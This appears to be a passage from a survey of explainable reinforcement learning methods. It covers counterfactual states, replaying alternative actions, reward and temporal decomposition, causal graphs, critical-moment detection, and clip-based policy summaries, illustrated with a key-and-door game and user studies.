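A generator might not find any of these edits. It can produce situations that are impossible in the game. For example, Olson and colleagues' generator put two submarines into a frame of Seaquest, where the player has only one. In a comparison that Saulières reproduces, the same method makes Ms. Pac-Man disappear. A user could conclude from this that the agent would turn left if its character did not exist.

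An edit can also work by exploiting a quirk of the network. Olson and colleagues warn that imperceptible changes to an image can give the intended action a high probability, so a high probability does not show that an edit is meaningful. Sparse reward probably makes this worse, because the key-and-door agent values its best action so little above waiting that a few faint specks might reverse the ranking. The smallest edit that changes the action could then have nothing to do with the key. One check is to redo the edit, changing only the object that the explanation names, and see whether the agent still switches actions.

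A user can also ask for a larger change than a different action. In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) searched for observations that would change measures of the agent's behaviour and outcomes, favouring those that were likely to occur. For the key-and-door agent, a user could ask what would reduce the expected return from 0.55 to almost 0. A few specks in the image are less likely to cause that drop than to change the agent's action.

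### Changes that someone could bring about

In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) adapted the usual criteria for counterfactuals to tasks in which one state leads to another. The changed state should produce the other decision and differ from the current state in few respects. It should also be reachable from the current state. A chess position may differ from the current one by only a few pieces and still be out of reach of any legal sequence of moves. To be useful as advice, a counterfactual must involve only changes the user can make, which rules out moving a door that the game fixes in place. It should also still work despite chance events, because a loan applicant who raises her income may find that the bank has raised its threshold.

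In Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, these ideas become measures of a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the present state $x$ to a changed state $x'$:

$$R = \text{length of } A, \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{a \in A} p(a), \qquad S = 1 - P(\text{agent chooses } a' \text{ in } x')$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent would take action $a$ at that point, which the method calculates by applying softmax to the Q-values. The program explores sequences in a simulator, keeps those that end with the agent choosing $a'$, and presents the one with the lowest weighted sum of the three measures. $F$ prevents misleading answers, such as saying that an agent would have gone to the door after collecting the red key when it always prefers the blue one.

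This measure would need adjusting for the key-and-door agent. Suppose its best action has a Q-value of 0.366, a fatal jump onto the skull has 0, and the other four actions have 0.362 each. Softmax gives the best action a probability of 0.18 and the jump 0.12, although the trained agent would always take the best action. $F$ would then barely distinguish the agent's normal route from one where it jumps onto the skull.

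In a small grid game, 121 people saw counterfactuals from either this search or GANterfactual-RL and then predicted what agents would do. Those who saw the search's counterfactuals were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the GANterfactual-RL group, but they were no better at choosing the right agent for a given purpose. GANterfactual-RL was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for images, which the grid game did not use.

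Whether a counterfactual situation can be reached from the current one matters more for advice than for explaining a past decision. The character cannot put the key back after picking it up, but a screen with the key on the ledge is still the best test of why the agent heads for the door. Similarly, "Had your income been higher, you would have got the loan" explains a refusal even if the applicant cannot raise her income.

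Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, provide for both in EARL, a software library for what-if questions. It combines the tree search from *RACCER* and a version of GANterfactual-RL for lists of numbers with two newer searches. One looks forward for actions that would lead to a different decision, and the other looks back for past actions that would have done so. They tested all four on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme:

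| Method | Time per explanation | Possible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| Tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| Forward search | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| Backward search | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL first needed more than half a day of training, and some of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as a station's capacity. The searches avoided such states by visiting only those the simulator could produce, an advantage that should carry over to game screens. But the agent received 38 numbers instead of images, no users judged the explanations, and even 35 seconds is too long for a remote operator.

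### Playing out the other action

EARL's searches can try different actions from the same moment only because the engineers added a function that restores the simulator to an earlier state. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) also relies on restoring earlier states, in this case to show users the results of an alternative action. Its method, COViz, forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its policy again, and records seven steps in all. It then reloads the earlier state and records what follows the agent's own choice. In the paper's highway simulation, a video shows the agent's car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from it.

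To select moments worth showing, the program compares the agent's value estimates at the ends of the two recordings:

$$Im(s_i) = \left| V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k}) \right|$$

where $k$ is the number of steps, $p$ marks the agent's choice and $q$ the alternative.

In one study, 115 people judged what three driving agents prioritized more, such as speed or changing lanes. People who saw only clips of the agents got 31% of the comparisons right. The figure was 42% with COViz, 45% with bars that split each action's expected return by type of reward, and 64% with both. The difference between COViz and the bars alone was not significant. In a second study with 49 people, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, although the combination again gave the best results.

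*ACTER* (2024) generates sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure. Here too, users preferred these explanations but did not learn to diagnose or correct failures any better than with simpler ones.

The highway agents earned rewards throughout a drive and received 25 numbers as input. The method is less suitable for the key-and-door agent. If a user asks at the start of the game why the agent doesn't go straight to the door, the program forces one step to the right, and the agent then turns round and goes for the key. Seven steps into the game, the real run is 93 steps from opening the door and has a value of 0.393, while the alternative is 95 steps away and has a value of 0.385. Neither video shows the key or the door. If the forced action were a jump onto the skull, the same seven steps would show why the agent avoided it.

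Running both versions to the end would show the door opening after 100 steps in one and 102 in the other, which still wouldn't answer the question. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can often reverse a single forced action, and suggest forcing a whole sequence. Here the program would have to walk the character all the way to the door so that the user could see it stay shut. But in longer recordings, later events influence the outcome more and the original choice matters less.

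The second-best action may not be the alternative the user had in mind, though the program could let the user choose. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that COViz handles only separate actions, such as left and right. A robot arm that can turn a joint by any angle has no obvious second-best action.

Chance can also distort the comparison. If the skull moves at random, the alternative may end badly through bad luck, so a fair comparison uses the same random events in both runs or averages many runs. Random events can usually be repeated in a simulator, but not on a street or in a factory. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) presents models that learn to predict how a different action would have turned out under the same random events, using what actually happened as a reference. These models were built to train agents, not to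 explain them. A video made with such a model would show only a prediction, so someone would first have to check the model's predictions against known outcomes.

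## Explaining a decision by its expected outcome

Replaying a decision with a different action requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Engineers who control the training can instead make the network predict outcomes in more detail than one number per action. A user can then see the predicted results of an action, such as a later delivery but fewer collisions. Other methods analyze whole episodes to find the steps that decided the result.

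### A separate value for each kind of reward

In reward decomposition, the designer sorts the rewards into named types before training. The network has one output for each combination of action and type, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, draw one bar for each type $c$, with the height

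$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

Suppose a delivery robot takes a footpath instead of the road, with these invented values:

| Type of reward | Footpath | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Saving battery | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Delivering on time | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | +3 |

Three bars are easy to read, but some agents have more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of the footpath add up to 4. The program adds advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds 4, and here the 6 points for avoiding collisions are enough. To find the disadvantages that make these advantages necessary, the program then removes the smallest advantage from the set and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh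 the rest. Here no advantages are left, so the late delivery is enough. The user reads that the footpath's greater safety outweighs the delay. The explanation leaves out the battery, but would include it if the safety advantage were only 3.5.

The bars make sense together only if they all describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore move each component towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a'),$$

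where $a^+$ is the action with the best total in the next state. They proved that the components converge to the correct values if the program stores them in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks.

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, estimates each component's value as if the agent will take the best action for that component alone. In a small grid game, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into the wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the bars showed that the agent's estimates for the other actions included both gold it could still collect and the treasure afterwards, though it collected neither. The bars correctly showed the numbers behind the choice, which helped the researchers find the fault. But a user who took them as a forecast would have been given a confident and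 wrong reason for the agent's behavior.

The researchers found two more problems in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket. Near the landing pad, shaping rewards for speed and distance determined the agent's choices almost entirely, while the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. An agent trained with the hybrid method also produced large positive estimates for some types of reward that could only be negative. The researchers traced this error, which a single total would have hidden, to the procedure that adjusted the network's weights. Both games gave the agents short lists of numbers instead of images, and the case studies were meant for developers. Milani and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that such explanations may help laypeople, but add that users need more information before they can act on the explanations.

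*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to agents that have both a policy and a critic. For these agents, the bars describe the critic, which may not match the policy, as happened in CoinRun.

For the key-and-door agent, reward decomposition produces a single bar labeled "door", which gives no information beyond the Q-values. Designers can make the explanation more informative by splitting this one reward over time, adding named events, or predicting which situations the agent will pass through.

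### Splitting the return by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace each Q-value with a list of the rewards the agent expects at each of the next $N$ steps, followed by one entry for everything later:

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\; \dots,\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}R_{t+i}\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

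The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value. In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values look similar, at 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins. The lists are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), so a user can see that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

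Training moves the first entry towards the reward just received. It moves each later entry towards the discounted value of the preceding entry in the next state, because a reward five steps away will be four steps away after the next action. The target for the last entry also includes the next state's last entry. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum of the entries, the network did not learn the correct entries.

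They added these lists to existing deep Q-networks for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man by training new networks to copy the old ones' behaviour. Training took about seven hours per network on one graphics card and ran about 10% slower than usual. In the runs with reported scores, the new agents did slightly better than the originals, scoring 399 points against 387 in Breakout, for example. However, the lists explain the new network, so a company that kept using the old one would be showing its users forecasts from a different agent.

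In Space Invaders, the lists showed an expected reward every eight or nine steps. The first two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while the third and fourth were spread over several steps because the agent was less certain when they would come. In Seaquest, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The list for firing had an early peak, the list for doing nothing had a slightly later one, and the two then converged, which suggests that waiting would only delay the shot. Researchers can also use the lists to make separate saliency maps for near and distant rewards. In one Breakout screen, the ball mattered most for the next step's reward and the bricks for the reward 40 steps away. These are all single examples that the researchers interpreted themselves.

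The method suits the key-and-door agent unusually well because its reward is always 0 or 1 and comes at most once, so dividing an entry by its discount gives the probability that the door opens at that step. A Q-value of 0.366 can mean certain success in 100 steps or an even chance of success in 31. With 40 entries, the even chance would appear as a peak at step 31 with a probability of 0.5. Certain success in 100 steps would leave all 40 entries at 0 and put the whole 0.366 in the separate final entry, so the user would learn only that success is at least 40 steps away. If each entry covered five steps instead of one, the list would reach 200 steps ahead, and this success would appear as a peak in the entry for steps 100 to 104.

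The list lets a user tell a long, safe route from a short, risky one. It shows when the door will open, but not that the agent has to fetch a key first. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) predicts a sequence of expected outcomes for each action, including actions the agent would not choose. If an engineer picked "has the key" as one of the outcomes, the forecast could show the agent getting the key at step 40 and opening the door at step 100.

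### Adding named subgoals

A designer can also reward the agent for reaching the key, which creates a second bar. Qing and colleagues describe a method that uses goals from human instructions to turn a sparse reward into a frequent one that people can interpret. Another approach is to use a hierarchical agent. According to Saulières, some of these agents label their subtasks in terms people can understand, and one method combines such an agent with reward decomposition to explain both its overall policy and its individual actions.

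Suppose the key-and-door agent receives an extra 0.5 for the key. At the start, its expected return consists of $0.5 \times 0.99^{40}$, or 0.334, for the key and 0.366 for the door. The user can see from the first number that the agent expects to get the key on its way to the door. Comparing actions is less helpful, because a step in the wrong direction delays both rewards by two steps, which lowers each component by only about 0.007.

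The extra reward also changes what the agent learns to pursue. Langosco and colleagues' agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need, even without a reward for keys. Rewarding an agent for collecting keys could strengthen this habit, and the explanation would then describe a problem the designer introduced by adding a reward to explain the agent.

Ng and colleagues' form of shaping avoids changing the best policy, but it leaves the explanation empty. If the potential $\Phi$ is 0 once the episode has ended, the terms for successive steps cancel, and the shaping component of the Q-value is

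$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

for every action. The bar that compares two actions therefore has a height of exactly 0. A subgoal reward can only help to explain a choice between actions if it also gives the agent a reason to choose differently.

A safer option is to train an output to predict whether the agent will pick up the key, but to exclude that output from the total that determines the action. This predicts the outcome without rewarding the agent for anything new.

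### Predicting the states along the way

Since nobody can in general recover the expected future from an agent's values afterwards, Yau and colleagues record it during training in what they call a belief map. For each action in each state, the map $\mathbf{H}$ stores how often the agent expects to pass through every other combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. After each step, the program applies

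$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the current visit and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning update with visits in place of rewards. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues proved that this holds throughout training if the program uses tables and starts them all at 0.

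In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, they subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one. In one situation, the maps showed two equally good routes, which the Q-values alone could not have revealed. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

When a Q-value is wrong, the map is wrong in the same way, which helps a developer who wants to know what the agent learned. An end user needs a warning that the map may not show what will really happen. With neural networks, a separate network learns the map and the proof no longer applies, so the map may also fail to match the Q-values. Yau and colleagues caution that this could lead people to attribute a false intention to an agent and hold the wrong party accountable after an accident.

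Belief maps are also hard to use with images. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Yau and colleagues divided four measurements into 162 states, and the network needed 648 outputs for the map. The key-and-door game has too many possible screens to list this way. The researchers suggest predicting visits to a small set of human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. For the key-and-door agent, the concepts could be "has the key" and "is near the skull", but someone would have to build a reliable detector for each.

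An agent can predict an event without aiming for it. If a lamp hangs above the route to the key, the agent expects to pass under it, but that is not why it goes left. Under the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. The agent intended to get the key, because going right would be at least as good as going left if it also gave the character the key. Passing under the lamp was a side effect, since going right would be no better if it also took the character under the lamp. An engineer could run the test for the key by editing the game's memory so that the character already has it.

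### Following a chain of causes

People often want to hear how one event leads to another, for example that the agent went left to get the key, which opens the door. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, generate such answers for agents that play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II:

1. An expert draws a graph of the game's main variables. Arrows show which variables affect which others, and each arrow has an action attached to it.
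2. While the agent trains, the program uses its experiences to fit an equation for each arrow, such as how the number of workers affects the number of supply depots when the agent builds one.
3. When a user asks "why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports only the first and last links of the chain to keep the answer short.
4. When a user asks "why not another action?", the program uses the equations to calculate the conditions under which the other action would have been best, and reports how they differ from the actual ones.

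For example, a user might ask why the agent built supply depots and not barracks. The program finds that the agent has one depot and would have favoured barracks if it had three. It answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

To test these answers, 120 people watched clips of the agent and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. People who had seen the causal explanations averaged 10.90 points, compared with 8.97 for those who had seen only which variables an action was likely to increase and 8.53 for those with no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, but the explanations did not significantly increase trust.

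The graph describes how the game works, which may not be how the agent makes its decisions. In CoinRun, an expert would draw an arrow from running right to reaching the coin, and another from the coin to the reward. The resulting explanation would be wrong for an agent that runs past the coin, even though it describes the game correctly. Madumal and colleagues checked whether their equations could predict the agent's actions. The simplest equations predicted them correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% in a game about a walking robot. For the robot, a user would often get a sensible chain of causes for an action the equations could not have predicted.

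Later methods don't need an expert to draw the arrows. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns them from data, but someone still has to divide the environment into variables. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also relies on experts to choose the variables. It then replays a trained agent's episodes and tests every pair of variables. A statistical model estimates how a change in one variable affects the next change in the other while the remaining variables stay the same. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects are in the same direction. It can also calculate the strength of each arrow at a particular moment in a game.

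The method does not need frequent rewards, because the arrows connect events in the game. The researchers used the arrows to predict the agent's actions and were right in 86% to 91% of cases across four games. An ordinary decision tree was slightly better in the simplest game and up to six percentage points worse in the others. In a small study, experienced players gave eight correct answers out of eight when they could see the graph for the current moment, and four out of eight when they had a list of important features instead. One player thought two arrows contradicted each other until the experimenter explained that they showed a trade-off.

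The arrows represent real causes only if the experts include every variable that matters. Otherwise, two events that tend to happen at the same stage of a game can look like cause and effect, which is why Zhang and colleagues added elapsed time as a variable. They state that the graphs model the agent's behaviour, not its internal reasoning. All these methods would need a program that turns the key-and-door agent's screens into variables such as "has the key", and any of its mistakes would carry over into the explanation.

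### Searching for the decisive moments

Methods for credit assignment can also help choose which moments to show a user. *RUDDER* (2018) moves a late return to the earlier steps that contributed to it. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes how RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's return and then splits this prediction into a contribution from each step. A simple way to split it is to credit each step with the change in the prediction, $g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the return predicted from the first $t$ steps. If the prediction jumps when the character picks up the key, that step gets the credit for the increase.

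Some later methods learn the contributions $\hat r$ directly by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(R - \sum_{t}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $R$ is the return of the whole episode. This checks only that the contributions add up. If the character always climbs the same ladder just before it takes the key, the program could give the credit to either step and fit the data equally well. Another method simply spreads the return evenly over all steps. That can help an agent learn, but it explains nothing.

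EDGE, a method from 2021, was designed for explanation. According to Cheng and colleagues, it collects episodes from the trained agent, then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of its predictions, to predict each episode's final reward. The fitted model indicates which time steps generally contribute most to the result. A related method, AIRS, uses a neural network to do the same for one episode that the user wants explained. Cheng and colleagues warn that the quality of these explanations depends heavily on the recorded episodes, which limits their use for states missing from those episodes. If the key was on the left in every recording, the recordings provide no evidence about what would matter with the key on the right.

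StateMask, from 2023, tests the agent's decisions by interfering with them. It trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether the agent follows its policy or acts at random. The mask learns to keep the difference

$$\bigl|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_{\text{mask}})\bigr|$$

small, where $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward with the normal policy and $\eta(\pi_{\text{mask}})$ is the expected total with the interruptions. It also needs an incentive to interrupt, since never doing so would make the difference 0. Steps at which the agent can act at random without losing reward count as unimportant. StateMask's developers showed people recordings with a coloured bar that indicated the importance of each frame, and used a questionnaire to support their claim that this helps people understand an agent. Researchers check both EDGE and StateMask by disturbing the agent at the steps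 marked as critical, which should reduce its reward much more than disturbing it elsewhere.

These methods can disagree about the key-and-door agent, because they define importance differently. Suppose a half-trained agent gets the key in half of its episodes and then opens the door in 80% of those. The prediction of success is 0.4 at the start, 0.8 after the pickup and 1 once the character is past the skull. A fully trained agent always succeeds, so its predictions are 1 throughout. For the last column, assume that a wasted action costs at most two steps, that the skull is 30 steps from the door, and that one of the six actions there is fatal:

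| Moment | Credit, half-trained agent | Credit, fully trained agent | Return lost by one random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing empty floor at the start | 0 | 0 | At most 0.007 |
| Picking up the key | 0.4 | 0 | At most 0.011 |
| Passing the skull | 0.2 | 0 | At least 0.12 |

Splitting the predicted return identifies the key, but only if the recordings include failures. If every episode succeeds, a model that predicts the result has nothing to learn from, and an agent that always succeeds is the kind a company would most likely offer its users. Replacing the agent's actions with random ones identifies the skull even when the agent never fails. It misses the key, because an agent that acts randomly in front of the key can still pick it up a moment later. A user who saw only the moments marked by StateMask could conclude that the key hardly matters, although the agent cannot open the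 door without it.

Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator. For example, a car could crash if it steered at random in traffic to test which of its decisions were important. Recorded drives are safer to analyse, but a good driving agent rarely crashes, so the recordings would contain few of the failures that these methods need.

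## Summarising behaviour in clips and in words

Marking the decisive moments in a recording helps someone who has watched it. A supervisor who must decide where an agent can run unattended needs an overview, but doesn't have time to watch hundreds of episodes. A program can select a few short clips or describe the agent's behaviour in words, though either summary leaves out most of the behaviour.

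### Choosing clips by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state by the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A large gap means that the wrong action would have serious consequences. The program runs the agent through 50 games and keeps a running list of the five states with the largest gaps. It saves a 40-step clip around each state, including ten steps after it, because a single frame is hard to interpret without context. It then ignores the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap.

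For the key-and-door agent, suppose that a wrong move on safe ground costs two steps, and that the skull comes within reach twice, once below the ledge and once on the way to the door:

| Moment | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing empty floor, 100 steps from the door | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.007 |
| Picking up the key | 0.542 | 0.531 | 0.011 |
| Standing on the ledge with the key, skull directly below | 0.547 | 0 | 0.547 |
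| Passing the skull, 30 steps from the door | 0.740 | 0 | 0.740 |
| Opening the door | 1 | 0.980 | 0.020 |

If every game runs the same way, all five clips will show the agent passing the skull on the way to the door. Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, reduces this repetition. It finds the saved state most similar to the new one and replaces it only if the new state has a larger gap. The moment on the ledge then no longer competes with the later one, so the summary can include both.

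The program needs to measure similarity, which is difficult with images. Huber, Weitz and André (2021) adapted the method to deep Q-networks that play Ms. Pac-Man from four greyscale frames, and compared states by the distance between their raw pixels. In the key-and-door game, two screens that differ only in the key and its icon would be very close by this measure, so the program might discard one as a duplicate even though the agent should do opposite things on them.

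They also had to change the score to subtract the second-best Q-value instead of the worst. Their agents had nine actions, some nearly interchangeable, such as "left" and "up-left". Two of the three agents hardly ever used certain actions, so the Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low.

With this score, the summary of the key-and-door agent would be very different. Passing the skull would score only 0.007 if waiting were safe, because the second-best action would delay the agent by just one step. Opening the door would score highest, at 0.01. A dangerous state would stand out only if it had a single safe action. Two programs could therefore summarise the same agent with almost no clips in common, so a viewer needs to know which score the program used.

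Other methods use other criteria. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared summaries based on one of six criteria with summaries that included an example of each. Saulières lists eight works that show single critical states instead of clips, though they define "critical" differently. One shows users a state in which the network violates a requirement that engineers were trying to verify. For someone who wants to know when an agent will fail, such a state is more useful than a clip of the agent avoiding danger.

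### What viewers never see

Milani and colleagues note that these scores favour extreme situations, in which the agent risks doing very badly, so a viewer learns little about its ordinary behaviour. If the key-and-door agent still climbs a ladder that leads nowhere, out of a habit from training, it loses so little reward that no clip will show the detour. The summary shows the agent picking up the key only if this happens shortly before something dangerous, as it does on the ledge.

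The program also relies on the agent's own Q-values, so it can miss mistakes that those values do not reflect. Suppose the network has wrongly learned that the skull is harmless when it comes from the right. The gap between the Q-values of the six actions is then small, so the program leaves out the moment a supervisor most needs to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

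Clips can only show situations that occurred in the simulated games. If the key was always on the left in those games, the clips can't show how the agent behaves when it is on the right. A summary also doesn't show how often its situations occur. A viewer who sees the agent die in one of five clips might conclude that it dies in a fifth of its games, when it may have died in only one of 50. Amir and Amir recommend telling users how likely each situation is.

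### Do clips help people judge an agent?

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time, and they scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the beginning of the recording, and 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips. The opening clips misled people because the best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and they expected it to die.

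In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two most similar agents were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. The two methods did not differ significantly for the other pairs of agents.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect whether they were right. For one pair of agents in the first experiment, people chose correctly significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see only a short summary don't realise what is missing. The agents in both experiments received seven hand-made features as input, so the results do not directly apply to agents that learn from images.

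Huber and colleagues filled that gap with a study of 133 participants and three agents trained on images with different rewards. One agent got the usual points, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants saw either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps laid over the video. They chose the better agent in each of three pairs. They also picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each wrong answer.

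| Clips | Saliency maps | Correct choices out of 3 | Score for objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.13 | 2.55 |

Guessing would give 1.5 correct choices, so people who saw random clips did barely better than chance. Selected clips helped significantly with both tasks when shown without maps, but only with the task about objects when shown with maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve results on either task. People who saw maps with the selected clips described the agents' strategies somewhat better in their own words, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

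Most participants never mentioned the maps when they explained their answers. Some people in the pilot studies misread the maps and thought an agent was good if the bright areas were spread widely, because it seemed to consider more information. Such an agent had not yet learned what was important. Participants with training in AI appeared to benefit from the maps, but each group had only four or five of them.

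The maps may also have been less effective because they were shown in a video. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the maps with the bars used in reward decomposition. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) draws on three such studies and concludes that explanations built into the agent, like these bars, worked better than post-hoc ones. He also found interactive images more effective than videos.

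### Showing where two agents disagree

Summaries made separately for two agents can hide the differences between them. If both agents are competent, the same moments may be important for both, and they may act the same way in them even if they behave differently elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) instead look for states where the two agents would choose different actions.

Their program lets one agent play and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When the choices differ, it lets the second agent take over for a few steps, records the result, then returns the game to the point of disagreement so the first agent can continue. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the playing agent determines which parts of the game they reach. The video shows both agents on the same screen, each marked by a coloured rectangle.

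To rank the disagreements, the program compares the states the two agents have reached after $h$ steps:

$$Im = \left| V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h}) \right|, \qquad V(s) = V^{L}(s) + V^{D}(s)$$

$L$ is the agent that was playing and $D$ is the one that disagreed. To value each state, the program puts both agents' estimates on the same scale and adds them.

In one study, 74 people compared three agents that played Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. The best agent scored 110,000 points on average and the others 50,000 and 55,000. For all three pairs of agents, people identified the better one significantly more often with disagreement clips than with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. A single clip of the best agent hopping back and forth between logs apparently misled many of those who saw the separate summaries. One participant called the agent "very indecisive".

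The second study was less convincing. Forty-five people watched driving agents with different rewards and judged, for example, which one gave more priority to keeping its distance. Disagreement clips helped significantly in one comparison, mostly because the separate summary of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In another comparison, the disagreement clips did slightly worse than separate summaries. Participants had no clear preference for either type of summary.

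The ranking works best when both agents value the same outcome more highly. It can fail when they pursue different goals. Suppose the key is now on the right, and one agent goes right to get it while the other goes left out of habit. After ten steps, each agent values its own position at 0.40 and the other's at 0.33. The two agents' values add up to 0.73 for each position, so the disagreement scores 0 and is likely to be left out of the video. A developer looking for differences in goals should therefore also check disagreements that the formula ranks low.

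Both this method and HIGHLIGHTS need a short list of possible actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes a method without this requirement for robots, whose movements are continuous. It chooses contrasting clips by measuring how far the behaviour of two robots diverges.

### Teaching people with chosen examples

Clips of important moments may not be the ones from which people learn most. *Toward robust policy summarization*, by Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, describes an approach in which the program assumes a model of how people learn and selects the examples from which such a learner could best reconstruct the policy. In a common model, viewers work out the agent's reward from its behaviour and then use it to predict what the agent will do.

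If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each example narrows down the possible weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\left(\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{other}}\right) \ge 0$$

Here $\mu$ lists how much of each feature a route collects, with later amounts discounted. The inequality means that the route shown must be at least as good as the alternative. Suppose a robot taxi loses 1 point of reward for every step and takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. Ignoring the discount, a viewer can infer that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least 2. If the taxi crosses the mud in another example to avoid a four-step detour, the penalty is at most 4.

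*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether people learn more from mistakes. Thirty-nine people learned the policies of a taxi and a skateboarding robot in small grid worlds. After watching correct examples, one group predicted the robot's route in new grids, and a second group also explained its predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. Narayan took most of the wrong routes from common mistakes by participants in earlier research.

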